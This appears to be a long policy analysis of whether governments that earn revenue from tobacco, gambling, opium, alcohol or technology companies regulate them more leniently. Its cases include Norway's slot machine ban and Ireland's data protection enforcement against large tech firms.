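States signed the settlement partly to reduce youth smoking, but they have spent little of the money on that goal. In fiscal 2026 they expected $21.7 billion from tobacco, two-thirds of it from taxes, and budgeted $728.6 million for programs that prevent smoking or help people quit. That is 3.4% of the revenue and 22% of the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets the recommendation, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* (2026), and 17 states spend less than a tenth of it. Meeting it in every state would take about 15% of tobacco revenue.

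The share has always been low, averaging 2.6% from fiscal 2000 to 2019, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *2018 State Report* (2018). It is higher now partly because revenue has fallen by a fifth since 2019.

Kentucky received $94.4 million in tobacco settlement money and directed none of it specifically to prevention (LexingtonKY.news, *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*). In 2003 the state was using settlement money to help its tobacco farmers switch to other crops. New York takes in more than $1 billion a year from tobacco, and the American Lung Association gave the state's prevention funding an F (Colangelo, 2026, *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*).

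These figures come from health groups that want more prevention spending, and they leave out other health programs. In their 2003 brief, the attorneys general said that more than half of that year's settlement money went to public health. A state that insures poor children with tobacco money hasn't wasted it, but the children's insurance then depends on cigarette companies' payments, as the attorneys general told Judge Byron.

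States may have neglected prevention because it has few defenders in a budget fight and produces most of its savings years later. That is a simpler explanation than that they wanted people to keep smoking, and a legislature with no tobacco revenue might neglect prevention too. The spending figures can't show which explanation is right. The settlement formula gives a state almost no reason to avoid prevention, and cigarette tax gives it a somewhat stronger one.

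Smoking fell steeply anyway, from about 24% of US adults in 1998 to nearly 10% now, or more than 26 million people. The settlement probably contributed, because the companies raised prices to pay for it and had to stop advertising on billboards. Smoke-free laws and higher tobacco taxes probably helped too, and the taxes raise money while cutting smoking. In 2002 alone, 21 states increased them. Smoking had been falling for decades before the settlement, so none of these measures explains the whole drop. But as a group, the states that relied on tobacco money neither stopped the decline nor seriously tried to.

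### When the government owns the company

China and Japan have a closer tie to the industry, because the government owns some or all of the main cigarette company.

In China, the tobacco regulator and the tobacco company are in effect one organization. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the trade, the China National Tobacco Corporation makes and sells nearly all the country's cigarettes, and the two share the same leadership. The company produces more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes. In 2023 it paid the state about 1.5 trillion yuan in taxes and profits, equal to roughly 7% of the government's general budget revenue.

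China joined the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control, which requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of a pack's main surfaces and recommends at least half. Chinese packs have text-only warnings that cover 35%. For years the ministry that supervises the monopoly also led the government's work on the treaty, until the health commission took over in 2018. Beijing banned smoking in indoor public places in 2015 and several other large cities have similar rules, but a national ban drafted in 2014 stalled. In 2018, about half of Chinese men smoked.

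State ownership can also weaken the effect of a tobacco tax. When China raised its cigarette tax in 2009, the state monopoly kept retail prices the same and paid the tax out of its profits. This moved money within the government but gave smokers no new reason to quit. When the government raised the tax again in 2015, retail prices rose too. Sales fell and tax revenue increased.

Japan's government depends on tobacco much less. Tobacco tax brings in about ¥2 trillion a year for national and local government, less than 2% of all tax revenue. The state also owns just over a third of Japan Tobacco and receives more than ¥100 billion a year in dividends. The finance ministry holds the shares and administers the Tobacco Business Act, whose aims include the sound development of the tobacco industry and stable revenue.

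In 2017, Japan's health ministry proposed banning smoking in restaurants, except in very small bars. Members of the governing party objected, and the law passed in 2018 exempted existing small restaurants with up to 100 square meters of customer space. The government estimated that this exempted about 55% of the country's restaurants. The objections were mostly about small businesses losing customers, so the state's shares in Japan Tobacco may have had little to do with the exemption. Tokyo's government, which also receives tobacco tax, passed a stricter rule the same year that covers restaurants of any size if they have employees.

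Japan has been more willing to raise taxes. It increased them sharply in 2010 and again in three steps from 2018 to 2021, and the share of adults who smoke fell from about 28% in 2003 to 16% in 2023. Its packs still carry only written warnings, though these grew from 30% to 50% of the main surfaces in 2020. A government protecting its revenue would likewise accept tax increases, which bring in money, and resist measures that only reduce sales. But the United States also relied on small written warnings for decades without owning a cigarette company. And Thailand, whose government wholly owns the country's main cigarette maker, has required picture warnings since 2005 and plain packaging since 2019.

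## When have governments restricted products that funded them?

Governments have sometimes banned or sharply restricted a product while they, or causes they supported, relied on revenue from it. Norway did this with slot machines, European colonial governments with opium, and the United States with alcohol. Fiscal dependence therefore does not always make governments lenient.

### Norway's slot machines

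Norwegians staked NOK 200 million on slot machines in 1990 and NOK 27.1 billion in 2005, when they staked more than three times as much on the machines as on the games of Norsk Tipping, the state lottery and sports betting company. These figures come from *HR-2007-01144-A* (2007), the judgment on the ban by Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett), and include winnings that players staked again. Players lost about NOK 5.3 billion on the machines in 2005, equal to less than 1% of the national budget. This was 45% of what Norwegians lost on all gambling that year, according to *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021).

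Very little of this money went to the treasury. *Decision No 492/09/COL* (2009), by the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European market rules in Norway, sets out how the surplus from each machine had to be split: at least 40% to charity, up to 40% to the private operator, and up to 20% to the owner of the premises. The state collected ordinary company tax from the operators. The Red Cross, the sea rescue society and other organizations depended on the machines far more than the government did.

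The charities also defended the machines. In 1998 the justice ministry proposed making the machines less accessible and less harmful. Parliament sent the proposal back with an order to maintain the charities' revenue, and the charities themselves said the amended version only wrote existing practice into the rules. In *Why Restrict?*, a study based on interviews with 13 people involved, Borch (2018) attributes the defeat to intense lobbying by the charities and the operators.

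Valgerd Svarstad Haugland, who became culture minister in 2001, had heard from relatives of problem gamblers in an earlier post. She proposed new limits in 2002 and met the same opposition, so she offered a deal that would give Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines and give ten large humanitarian organizations 18% of its surplus if they accepted. They did, and Parliament passed the law in 2003. Borch thinks it would probably have failed without the deal. The ministry divided the 18% according to what each organization had earned from the machines, which gave the Red Cross more than a third of it. Charities that had stayed out of the business because of the harm it did were understandably annoyed.

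The private operators had no such deal. They sued and won in the first court in 2004, but lost on appeal in 2005 and in the Supreme Court in 2007. Meanwhile, a local campaign spread from Lyngen, a municipality in the far north. Lill-Tove Bergmo, whose husband was recovering from a gambling problem, helped get the machines removed there in 2004. By 2006, towns were competing to be the first to ban them completely. The government stopped the machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed them at the end of June 2007.

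Norsk Tipping's replacement machines arrived mainly in 2009, and there were only about a fifth as many as before. Players need a personal card, which enforces a limit on losses and lets them exclude themselves from gambling on the machines. The machines don't pay out cash and have quieter sounds and lights, according to the Nordic Welfare Centre. A reporter who visited an Oslo gambling arcade for Connecticut Public's *How much can you afford to lose?* (2025) compared it to "a sterile office suite".

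The charities had no income from either the old machines or Norsk Tipping for 18 months. To cover the gap, the government gave them about NOK 1 billion from Norsk Tipping's investment fund over 2008 and 2009. According to the Norwegian government's website, the Red Cross's share was NOK 331 million (Regjeringen, 2007).

### Gambling before and after the ban

Engebø and colleagues combined 14 years of telephone surveys, with 2,000 people a year, and set them beside other national figures:

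| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Played slot machines outside bingo halls in the past year | 18.7% (2005–07) | 1.5% (2008–13) |
| Gambled at all in the past year | 82.1% (2005–07) | 76.3% (2008–13) |
| Gambled on foreign websites in the past year | 3.6% (2005–07) | 4.2% (2008–13) |
| Total gambling losses | NOK 11.7 billion (2005) | NOK 7.9 billion (2008) |
| Calls to the national gambling helpline | 2,100 (2005) | 657 (2008) |
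| Moderate-risk and problem gamblers | 5.5% (2005) | 3.6% (2008) |

Some players went elsewhere. The Norwegian Gaming Authority estimated that people staked at least NOK 5.3 billion on foreign websites in 2006 (Lotteri- og stiftelsestilsynet's *Statistikk 2006* (2007)) and at least NOK 6.3 billion in 2007 (Lotteritilsynet's *Statistikk 2007* (2008)). But stakes in the licensed market fell by NOK 10.8 billion over the same period, even though the machines ran for half of 2007. Another study followed 1,293 former machine players through the ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems afterward. It found no sign of an illegal market.

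The evidence on addiction is less consistent. SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* (2009) surveyed the population before and after the ban and found no significant change in the prevalence of gambling problems. The rate in the table also rose to 4.4% in 2010 before falling to 3.0% in 2013, and the surveys used different populations and methods. The telephone surveys had very low response rates, at 10% in 2010. Engebø, who works at the Gaming Authority, and colleagues had no comparison country without a ban, and gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark, though more gradually in Sweden. The ban clearly ended most machine gambling and reduced total losses. It probably also reduced harm, since the fall in helpline calls is hard to explain otherwise, but the size of that reduction is unknown.

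Some of those gains didn't last. Norsk Tipping launched online casino games in 2014 to draw players from foreign sites, with mandatory limits on losses. The rate of moderate-risk and problem gambling was back at 4.5% by 2019, and the researchers who measured it thought phones and riskier games might be the cause. The rate has since fallen again, after a ban on advertising by foreign operators, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*.

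### What did the Norwegian state stand to lose?

Norway restricted gambling while Denmark, which had similar politics and a similar welfare state, liberalized it. In *Money over misery* (2017), Jensen attributes the difference to the unintended effect of a budget reform. In 1990 the Norwegian state took 38.9% of gambling revenue. In 1992 an administrative reform pooled the money from lotteries and sports betting and divided it among sport, culture and research. The treasury gave up its share, and in exchange moved some research spending out of the ordinary budget. When slot machines became a scandal a decade later, Norwegian politicians were free to focus on addiction, while the Danish state was still collecting gambling revenue. Jensen concludes that politicians put addiction first "only when the state itself is not directly benefitting from the activity".

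Borch disagrees. None of her interviewees gave the lack of a fiscal interest as a reason, and several thought money had been a motive for the monopoly. The director of the Gaming Authority told her that Norsk Tipping had initiated the monopoly to channel money from the machines to the voluntary sector. The head of the operators' association claimed that Svarstad Haugland had privately admitted wanting the money for the state, but his account was secondhand, and her reform had put the private operators out of business. The interviews took place in 2015, long after the events, and Borch treats the accounts as official versions, not as true motives.

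Jensen and Borch could both be partly right, because Jensen is describing the treasury, which had little direct revenue to lose, and Borch is describing the causes that Norsk Tipping funded, which had something to gain. Norway is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the government itself had almost no revenue at stake. The government took a product away from private companies and charities and gave a milder version of it to a company it owned.

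Norway still accepted a lasting loss of revenue. *On the efficiency of Nordic state-controlled gambling companies* (Nikkinen and Marionneau, 2021) reports that in 2017 Norway's two state gambling companies produced less than half as much public money as Finland's, after adjusting for prices, although the two countries have similar populations. Slot machines were the Finnish company's most profitable product. If the Norwegian government had wanted as much money as possible, it would have brought back all 19,000 of the old machines and run them itself.

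### Opium monopolies in Southeast Asia

The colonial governments of Southeast Asia had much more revenue to lose. At the start of the twentieth century, opium provided about half the revenue of the Straits Settlements, the British colony that included Singapore. From the 1890s, European colonial governments across the region replaced private tax collectors with state opium monopolies, which controlled the legal trade until the 1940s. Officials said they were gradually reducing consumption, but critics called them hypocrites because they kept collecting the revenue.

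The end of the colonial opium trade is usually attributed to pressure from outside the colonial governments. Berridge (2021), in *Empires of Vice*, a review of Diana Kim's book of the same name, lists growing medical opposition, moral campaigns and the League of Nations' control system. Kim, a political scientist at Georgetown University, gives more of the credit to officials in the opium monopolies, whose reports and letters she spent about 22 months reading in archives in Europe and Southeast Asia. Because opium was involved in everything from prisons to immigration, these officials had to describe and solve one problem after another. In The Docket's *An Interview with Diana Kim about Empires of Vice*, she argues that the problems the officials recorded grew until they threatened the stability and legitimacy of colonial rule.

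French Indochina's opium monopoly was supposed to support the budget but became a risk to it. Customs directors reported fictitious opium sales, which Kim traced to emergency funds and overdrawn accounts that the administration had used since the 1910s to import opium from India and China. The borrowing led to debt crises in the 1920s, and by the 1930s tons of opium were rotting in the basement of the Bank of Indochina in Hanoi.

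In the Straits Settlements, an official named Arthur Meek Pountney designed a reserve fund to replace the opium revenue, so that the colony could save for the loss while it was still selling the drug. One newspaper critic, writing as "Simple Simon", said he smelled a rat. The suspicion was reasonable, because a government can postpone a ban indefinitely while it builds up a fund. But a treasury with savings has less reason to object to a ban.

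Kim makes a good case that the officials were often ambivalent about their work, and that greed doesn't explain everything they wrote. Their files are weaker evidence of what ended the trade. The monopolies were still selling opium when Japan invaded. In 1943, with the colonies under Japanese occupation and the United States pressing for a ban, Britain promised to abolish the monopolies when it returned. Half a century of gradual restriction is about what one would expect from governments that wanted to stop but couldn't easily afford to. Harsh prohibition came later, and by the 1970s nearly every country in the region had introduced the death penalty for drug offenses.

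### Prohibition and the income tax

In 1910, taxes on alcohol supplied about 30% of US federal revenue. Ten years later the country banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks.

The federal government found another source of money before Prohibition. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913 with the support of many prohibitionists, allowed Congress to tax incomes without dividing the burden among the states by population. The First World War then led to much higher taxes. The top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, and by 1920 taxes on incomes and profits provided more than half of federal revenue. By the time Congress sent the Prohibition amendment to the states in December 1917, it no longer needed the revenue from alcohol taxes.

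The pressure for Prohibition came from Protestant churches, women's organizations and above all the Anti-Saloon League, a lobby that could swing close elections. Wartime hostility toward German American brewers also helped. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60% or 70% as illegal suppliers took over. They inferred this from evidence such as cirrhosis deaths and arrests for drunkenness, because nobody recorded illegal sales.

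The Depression cut receipts from the federal income tax, which had replaced lost alcohol revenue, from about $2.4 billion in fiscal 1930 to about $750 million in 1933. In March 1933 Congress legalized weak beer and taxed it at $5 a barrel. Sales began in April, and in December the states completed the repeal of Prohibition. Alcohol taxes provided about 9% of federal revenue in fiscal 1934.

Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard argued in *The Price of Prohibition*, a 1994 law review article, that revenue explains both the adoption and the repeal of Prohibition, because the income tax made Prohibition affordable and the collapse of income tax revenue made repeal attractive. The timing fits well, and some people said as much at the time. Pierre du Pont, an industrialist who helped lead the repeal campaign, hoped that a liquor tax would allow the government to do without an income tax, though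 it did not. But repeal also promised jobs when about a quarter of workers were unemployed, and many voters were tired of gangsters and of a law that their neighbors ignored. The Depression strengthened the arguments about revenue and jobs at the same time, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

State bans provide a partial check on the theory. About half the states had banned alcohol by the time Congress acted, even though the federal income tax did nothing to replace their lost license fees. Losing this revenue evidently didn't stop them, but many were rural and had few saloons to tax, so they had less to lose than New York did.

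### Tobacco taxes, which pay for themselves

High tobacco taxes are the easiest restriction for a treasury to accept because smokers respond only weakly to price. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes typically reduces sales by about 4%, a price elasticity of −0.4.

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $8, of which $4 is tax, and people buy 100 million packs a year. The government could add 80 cents to the tax or restrict where people smoke, with the same effect on sales.

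| Policy | Price of a pack | Packs sold | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $8.00 | 100 million | $400 million |
| Tax raised by 80 cents | $8.80 | 96 million | $461 million |
| Smoking restricted in public places | $8.00 | 96 million | $384 million |

The two policies reduce smoking equally, but a finance ministry would gain $61 million from one and lose $16 million from the other. In general, if *e* is the size of the elasticity and *s* is tax as a share of the price, a small tax increase raises revenue as long as *e* × *s* is less than 1. Here *e* × *s* is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the government could raise the tax a lot before revenue began to fall.

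A tobacco tax increase is weak evidence that a government would put health before revenue, because it can serve both. A measure that raises no revenue is better evidence. Australia adopted one in 2012, when it became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, which then provided roughly 2% of federal tax revenue. It then raised its tobacco tax by 12.5% a year for most of the decade. Health groups wanted the increases, and so did the treasurer, because the first four were expected to raise A$5.3 billion. The share of Australians who smoked every day fell from 12.8% in 2013 to 8.3% in 2022–23.

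Revenue rose too, to about A$16 billion in 2019–20. It then fell, and by 2025 the government expected only A$7.4 billion for the year. Some smokers had quit, but many had switched to illegal cigarettes that cost far less. The elasticity of −0.4 measures how much people cut down on smoking when prices rise, but sales of taxed cigarettes can fall much faster once cheap illegal ones are easy to buy.

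### Problems with learning from famous cases

People write more about scandals than about governments that quietly gave up a little revenue to limit a product, so notorious failures make up too much of the record. The cases above have the opposite bias, since they were included because a restriction went through. Neither group shows how often dependent governments restrict a product. Successes are also scarce, and the Norwegian researcher Ingeborg Rossow told the Nordic Welfare Centre that there were only four empirical examples of restricting gambling.

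Comparing countries at one moment has a different flaw, because it can't show whether low dependence led to strict rules or resulted from them. *Does the System Matter?* (Marionneau, Mandolesi et al., 2022) puts public revenue from gambling at the equivalent of 0.6% of the national budget in Norway and 2.2% of the central government's tax revenue in Finland. Finland also allowed slot machines in many more places. Norway's figure is low partly because it had already removed the machines, so the comparison doesn't establish that dependence makes governments more lenient.

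Companies also choose where to operate. Bookmakers set up in Australia's Northern Territory because it taxed them lightly, and casinos grew up in Nevada when most other states banned them. A place whose voters like gambling will tend to have loose rules and a lot of gambling revenue, even if its officials never think about the budget. Lobbying and jobs can produce the same pattern, since an industry that pays a lot of tax is usually also a big employer with good lobbyists.

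A convincing test would measure each government's dependence before the rule was debated, and that dependence would have to change for reasons unrelated to the product's dangers. Norway's budget reform of 1992 comes close. The government gave up its share of gambling revenue to simplify its accounts, years before the panic over slot machines, so concern about addiction can't have caused the change. This makes Jensen's comparison more persuasive than most, but it covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. Only Denmark was in the EU, and Norway had oil money. Borch's interviewees didn't mention the oil money, but she can't rule out its influence.

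The political scientists Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) used yearly data from 1964 on US states without a lottery to estimate what made them more likely to adopt one. States were more likely to do so when they were in poor fiscal health, when it was an election year, and when their neighbors already had lotteries. This is good evidence that governments short of money turn to gambling. It doesn't show that they regulate gambling more loosely once they receive revenue from it, which is the claim that matters for fiscal dependence.

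### What made restriction possible

Norway comes close to a before-and-after test of whether compensation makes restrictions easier to pass. In 1998 Parliament blocked limits on slot machines because charities would lose money. Five years later it approved a far more drastic measure that protected the charities' income. Other things had changed, including the minister and what people knew about addiction, but the charities' acceptance seems to have been decisive. Britain similarly used a tax on online casino games to make up the loss from its stake cut.

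Replacement money also has to be available when the revenue is lost. Norway filled an 18-month gap with a special payment. The United States already had a large income tax when Prohibition began. Pountney tried to save in advance. Massachusetts didn't need a replacement when it cut its lottery advertising, because revenue kept rising.

It matters less whether the replacement money covers everyone. Norway's private operators lost their whole business and fought the change in every court available. They failed because the charities that had made the machines seem respectable had already changed sides. Earmarking usually makes a product harder to restrict because the organizations it funds defend the product, but in Norway the reverse happened. Those organizations are also the ones a government can most easily buy out, since they want the money and have no particular attachment to the product.

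Replacing the revenue removes an objection to a restriction but gives nobody a reason to act, so somebody in office still has to want it. Svarstad Haugland did, and so did the Anti-Saloon League's many allies in Congress. Norway also had a grassroots campaign, many newspaper stories about ruined families, and, by 2002, fairly clear evidence that slot machines were more dangerous than lotteries. It would have been much harder to build the same coalition against a product whose harm was still in dispute.

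Governments can also come to depend on the replacement for a restricted product. When the EFTA Court upheld the Norwegian monopoly, it reasoned that a state company would probably fight addiction better than organizations that "partly rely on revenues from gaming machines". The operators answered that the monopoly moved the conflict of interest to the state, which now had to both control gambling and raise money from it. They had a point, since sport's share of Norsk Tipping's surplus has grown from 33% in 1995 to 64%, and one therapist told Borch that the sports association "constantly" demanded more. Norsk Tipping is restrained by the card and maximum loss that every player on its machines has. As long as the government keeps those limits, the company can't make up a shortfall by letting its heaviest players lose without limit.

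## Did technology taxes soften Ireland's data protection enforcement?

Ireland is the closest existing example of a state that both taxes and regulates large technology companies. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there. They pay Irish corporation tax, and an Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), leads the EU's investigations into how they use people's data. Recommendation feeds use that data, so privacy law can apply to products designed to hold attention. For years critics have accused the DPC of being lenient with the companies it oversees.

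### Why an Irish regulator decides for Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. It makes a company that operates across the EU answer mainly to one "lead" authority, in the country where the company has its European headquarters. If someone in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about Facebook, the complaint goes to Dublin. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) reports that 61% of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority had started with a regulator in another country.

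The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other countries' authorities, which can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by majority vote, and the lead authority has to follow the result. In an ordinary case, though, the Board can't vote until the lead authority has finished its draft.

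### How much tax comes from three companies

*More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), an analysis for Ireland's budget watchdog, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, estimates that three groups of companies paid about €13 billion in corporation tax in 2024, 46% of the country's total. Two of them, both technology companies, paid almost €11 billion of that. *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (The Irish Times, 2026) identifies the groups as Apple, Microsoft and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Cronin describes the estimates as cruder than the Council would like, because the companies' Irish subsidiaries don't publish enough information. But the estimates are consistent with Microsoft's annual results. The company paid €5.7 billion of Irish tax in the year to June 2026, more than in any other jurisdiction, according to The Currency.

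The top three groups' share of corporation tax slipped to about 43% in 2025, according to *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026), an article on the Council's December report. But total corporation tax receipts rose 17% that year to almost €33 billion (NewsIreland.EU, *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent*, 2026), so the three paid more than before, about €14 billion. Corporation tax made up 31% of all Irish tax in 2025, up from 4% in 1984 (Cronin, *Corporation tax*, 2026). The three groups therefore supplied about 13% of the country's tax, while Australian states get about 8% of theirs from the entire gambling industry. Receipts are still climbing, and Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion in November 2026 alone, helped by strong technology earnings (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026).

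The money would be very hard to replace. The finance department estimates that €18.8 billion of this year's corporation tax is "excess", meaning activity in the Irish economy can't explain it. The government puts some of the money into savings funds but spends most of it. Seamus Coffey, who chairs the Council, said the government was "building higher on a narrower base". The Council expects that without the €18.8 billion, the government would run a deficit of almost €11 billion.

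A privacy ruling would put much less tax revenue at risk than a company moving its headquarters out of Ireland. If a ruling reduced the profits that a company reports in Ireland by €1 billion, the government would lose €150 million at the 15% minimum rate that now applies to large companies. That is less than half a percent of its corporation tax. Cronin lists tighter regulation among the things that could sharply reduce technology profits, but he points to US tax, trade and industrial policy as what might make companies relocate. A privacy fine probably would not drive Apple away, though a minister's fear that it would could still influence the minister's decisions.

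### Slow, settled and overruled

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* (2021) calculated that by the end of 2020 the DPC had issued final decisions in only four of the 196 cases it led, or 2%. The count came from a letter by Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner. At about the same time, the DPC told the Irish government that it had concluded 80% of its GDPR cases. Both figures could be right, because a regulator can conclude a case without a formal decision.

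By April 2023 the DPC had concluded 975 of the cross-border complaints it led, and 83% of these ended in what it calls amicable resolution "in the interests of the complainant". A settlement can suit someone who only wants a company to hand over or delete their data, and it is much faster than an investigation. But it doesn't require the company to change how it treats everyone else. EDRi's *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU's fightback* (2025), an article by a policy adviser at a network of digital rights groups, says that the DPC often treats a complaint as withdrawn unless the complainant actively objects.

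ICCL's *5 years* (2023) examined the decisions that followed an investigation, using the EDPB's public register up to late 2022 and some decisions from January 2023. It found that the Board had overruled the DPC in 67% of them and demanded tougher action. The first version gave the figure as 75%, which newspapers reported, but ICCL corrected it two weeks later after the Board reclassified one decision. There were so few decisions that this moved the result by eight percentage points, as would happen if six out of eight became six out of nine. ICCL also found that the Board had overruled only one other country, once. That comparison is a little unfair to Ireland, since few other authorities lead cases against companies that attract attention across Europe.

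In 2020, seven other regulators formally criticized the DPC's first decision on a large technology company, which concerned Twitter. The French authority complained that the DPC had relied on Twitter's own statements instead of investigating. Willem Debeuckelaere, a former head of the Belgian authority, said the Irish seemed to be "pulling out all the stops to avoid taking a decision" in a case about Facebook. An advocate general at the EU's top court described "persistent administrative inertia". ICCL attributes the phrase to the court itself, but an advocate general's opinions advise the judges and don't bind them.

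When the Board told the DPC to investigate how Meta uses particularly sensitive data, the DPC sued the Board. It lost.

### Large fines, mostly unpaid

The DPC's record since 2021 looks very different when measured by fines. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in total, half of it through the four fines below.

| Company | Year | Fine | What happened to the DPC's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 2021 | €225 million | DPC proposed €30–50 million, and the Board required more |
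| Facebook (Meta) | 2023 | €1.2 billion | DPC proposed no fine, and the Board required one |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 2024 | €310 million | No authority objected |
| TikTok | 2025 | €530 million | No authority objected |

The first two fines support the critics as much as the DPC, because other countries pushed for most of the total. The later two are better evidence that the DPC is a tough regulator. It may have changed its mind about what these violations deserve, or learned what the Board would accept.

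The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies have paid barely €20 million of the fines, less than half a percent of the total. The DPC can't be blamed for that, because an Irish court has to confirm each fine before it is due, and companies can appeal first. Paid fines go to the Irish treasury, so a government interested only in this year's revenue would want the DPC to impose more fines and collect them sooner.

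In its defense, the DPC points to the complaints it has cleared, including 92% of those it received in 2018. Helen Dixon, who ran it until 2024, told the European Parliament that her critics in other countries had failed "to understand key concepts". Investigating technology companies is also hard, because the DPC has to work out what a company's software does with data, then write a decision that can survive objections from other regulators and a lawsuit from the company, which has far more lawyers.

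Lack of money explains some of the early delay, but probably not all of it. ICCL blamed slowing budget growth in 2021, and a former employee told it that handling complaints on the DPC's old computer system was like running a payroll "with an abacus". ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) reports that the DPC by then had the fifth-largest budget among Europe's data protection authorities, and ICCL no longer considered funding the main problem.

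### Enforcement in 2026

On September 21, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Google €403 million for how it had handled location data. The DPC's notice (Data Protection Commission, 2026) lists violations in three features, including keeping data for too long, and gives Google six months to comply. The DPC's deputy commissioner said users might not have known that Google was using their location to influence them with ads. Consumer groups had complained as early as 2018, and the DPC opened the inquiry in February 2020. It then took more than six and a half years to rule on less than two years of conduct. Google had by then changed several of its practices, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

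A smaller case followed in November, when the DPC fined the company behind Tinder €11 million over users' requests for their own data (EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026)).

The DPC is still the lead regulator for the personal data that companies use to train and run AI. It moved unusually fast against X over the Grok chatbot and obtained a settlement. Johnny Ryan, who runs ICCL's technology unit, writes in the Irish Examiner (*Ireland is big tech's lapdog*) that the settlement appears to have collapsed.

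Ireland has a smaller role under the EU's 2024 AI Act, which doesn't copy the GDPR's system of lead authorities. National regulators mostly police AI systems in their own markets, and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Ireland has divided its national duties among several existing regulators, including the DPC. The Commission also took charge of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which is why it issued the findings against TikTok's addictive design. ICCL had warned in 2021 that other countries were unlikely to give Ireland more power under that law while its backlog of privacy cases was growing.

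Ireland gained another kind of influence on July 1, when it took over the EU Council's rotating presidency for six months. As president, it chairs the talks among member states and can speed up or slow down a law, and the EU is revising its technology and AI rules. Ryan called on Ireland to withdraw from the talks on those rules, citing a leaked Facebook memo about its previous presidency in 2013, when governments were negotiating the GDPR. According to the memo, Facebook's executives left a meeting believing that the prime minister, Enda Kenny, would use Ireland's "significant influence" to get them a good outcome. The memo is evidence of what the company thought it had been promised, but the GDPR, adopted three years later, was still one of the strictest laws of its kind in the world.

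### Did the tax cause the leniency?

Meta and TikTok account for most of the total value of the DPC's fines, and neither is among Ireland's top three taxpayers. Apple is, and it has received no large fine. Apple's tax payments may have protected it, but it also earns most of its money from devices and services, so it may have had less reason than Meta to break privacy law. Microsoft is a better test because it is a top taxpayer that also owns a social network, LinkedIn. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million, about 5% of what Microsoft now pays Ireland in tax each year.

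Multinationals also bring in payroll taxes and VAT, as Cronin (2026) points out in *More than corporation tax*. Meta and Google employ thousands of well-paid people in Dublin, so Ireland has a financial interest in those jobs as well as in corporation tax. From outside, it would be hard to tell which of these interests lay behind any leniency in enforcement.

The timing also counts against a simple version of the theory, in which more dependence means weaker enforcement. Corporation tax receipts almost doubled between 2021 and 2024, and the top three groups' share rose from about a third to almost half, yet the DPC imposed its largest fines in those years. Pressure from the Board was also growing, though, and enforcement might have weakened without it.

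It is also unclear how the finance ministry's worries would reach the DPC. In Britain's dispute over betting machines, the Treasury and the ministers who wanted lower stakes belonged to the same government. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent, and no minister approves the DPC's decisions. But the government sets the DPC's budget and chooses its commissioners. It has resisted an independent review of the DPC, and in 2025 it appointed Niamh Sweeney, formerly a senior Meta lobbyist, as one of three commissioners. Dixon has since joined a law firm that represents Meta against the DPC. These facts fit regulatory capture better than fiscal dependence, since Meta isn't one of the companies the budget relies on most.

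In one clear case, the Irish government put its relationship with a large taxpayer ahead of immediate revenue. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion of back taxes from Apple. Ireland fought the order alongside Apple for eight years, and lost. It was defending the tax rules that had attracted companies to the country. The case shows how much revenue ministers were willing to give up to keep Ireland attractive to those companies, although the ministers did not run the Data Protection Commission.

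The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was slow, and in its early big cases it was more lenient than its peers. Nobody has produced a document or a witness linking this to tax. A better test would compare how long the DPC took to handle similar complaints against companies that pay a lot of Irish tax and companies that pay little.

### What outside override can and can't fix

The other authorities had no stake in Ireland's budget. When they overruled the DPC on WhatsApp, the fine rose to at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed. Letting other authorities overrule a regulator can correct a lenient penalty without anyone having to prove why it was lenient, which is the main advantage for other governments that tax the companies they regulate.

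The GDPR gives other data protection authorities few ways to deal with delay in Ireland. They have sometimes acted on their own, as Hamburg's did with Google in 2019 and Italy's did with TikTok in 2021, but the law allows this only in limited circumstances. From 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will generally require lead authorities to produce a draft decision within 15 months, or 27 in complex cases. Ireland's Google inquiry would have missed even the longer deadline by years.

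Regulators outside Ireland have their own bias. A German regulator who votes for a huge fine on Meta doesn't have to worry about Irish jobs or tax revenue, just as the DPC doesn't bear most of the harm to German users. Majority voting among more than two dozen authorities probably dilutes any one country's interests, but most of the countries voting would lose little from a large fine.

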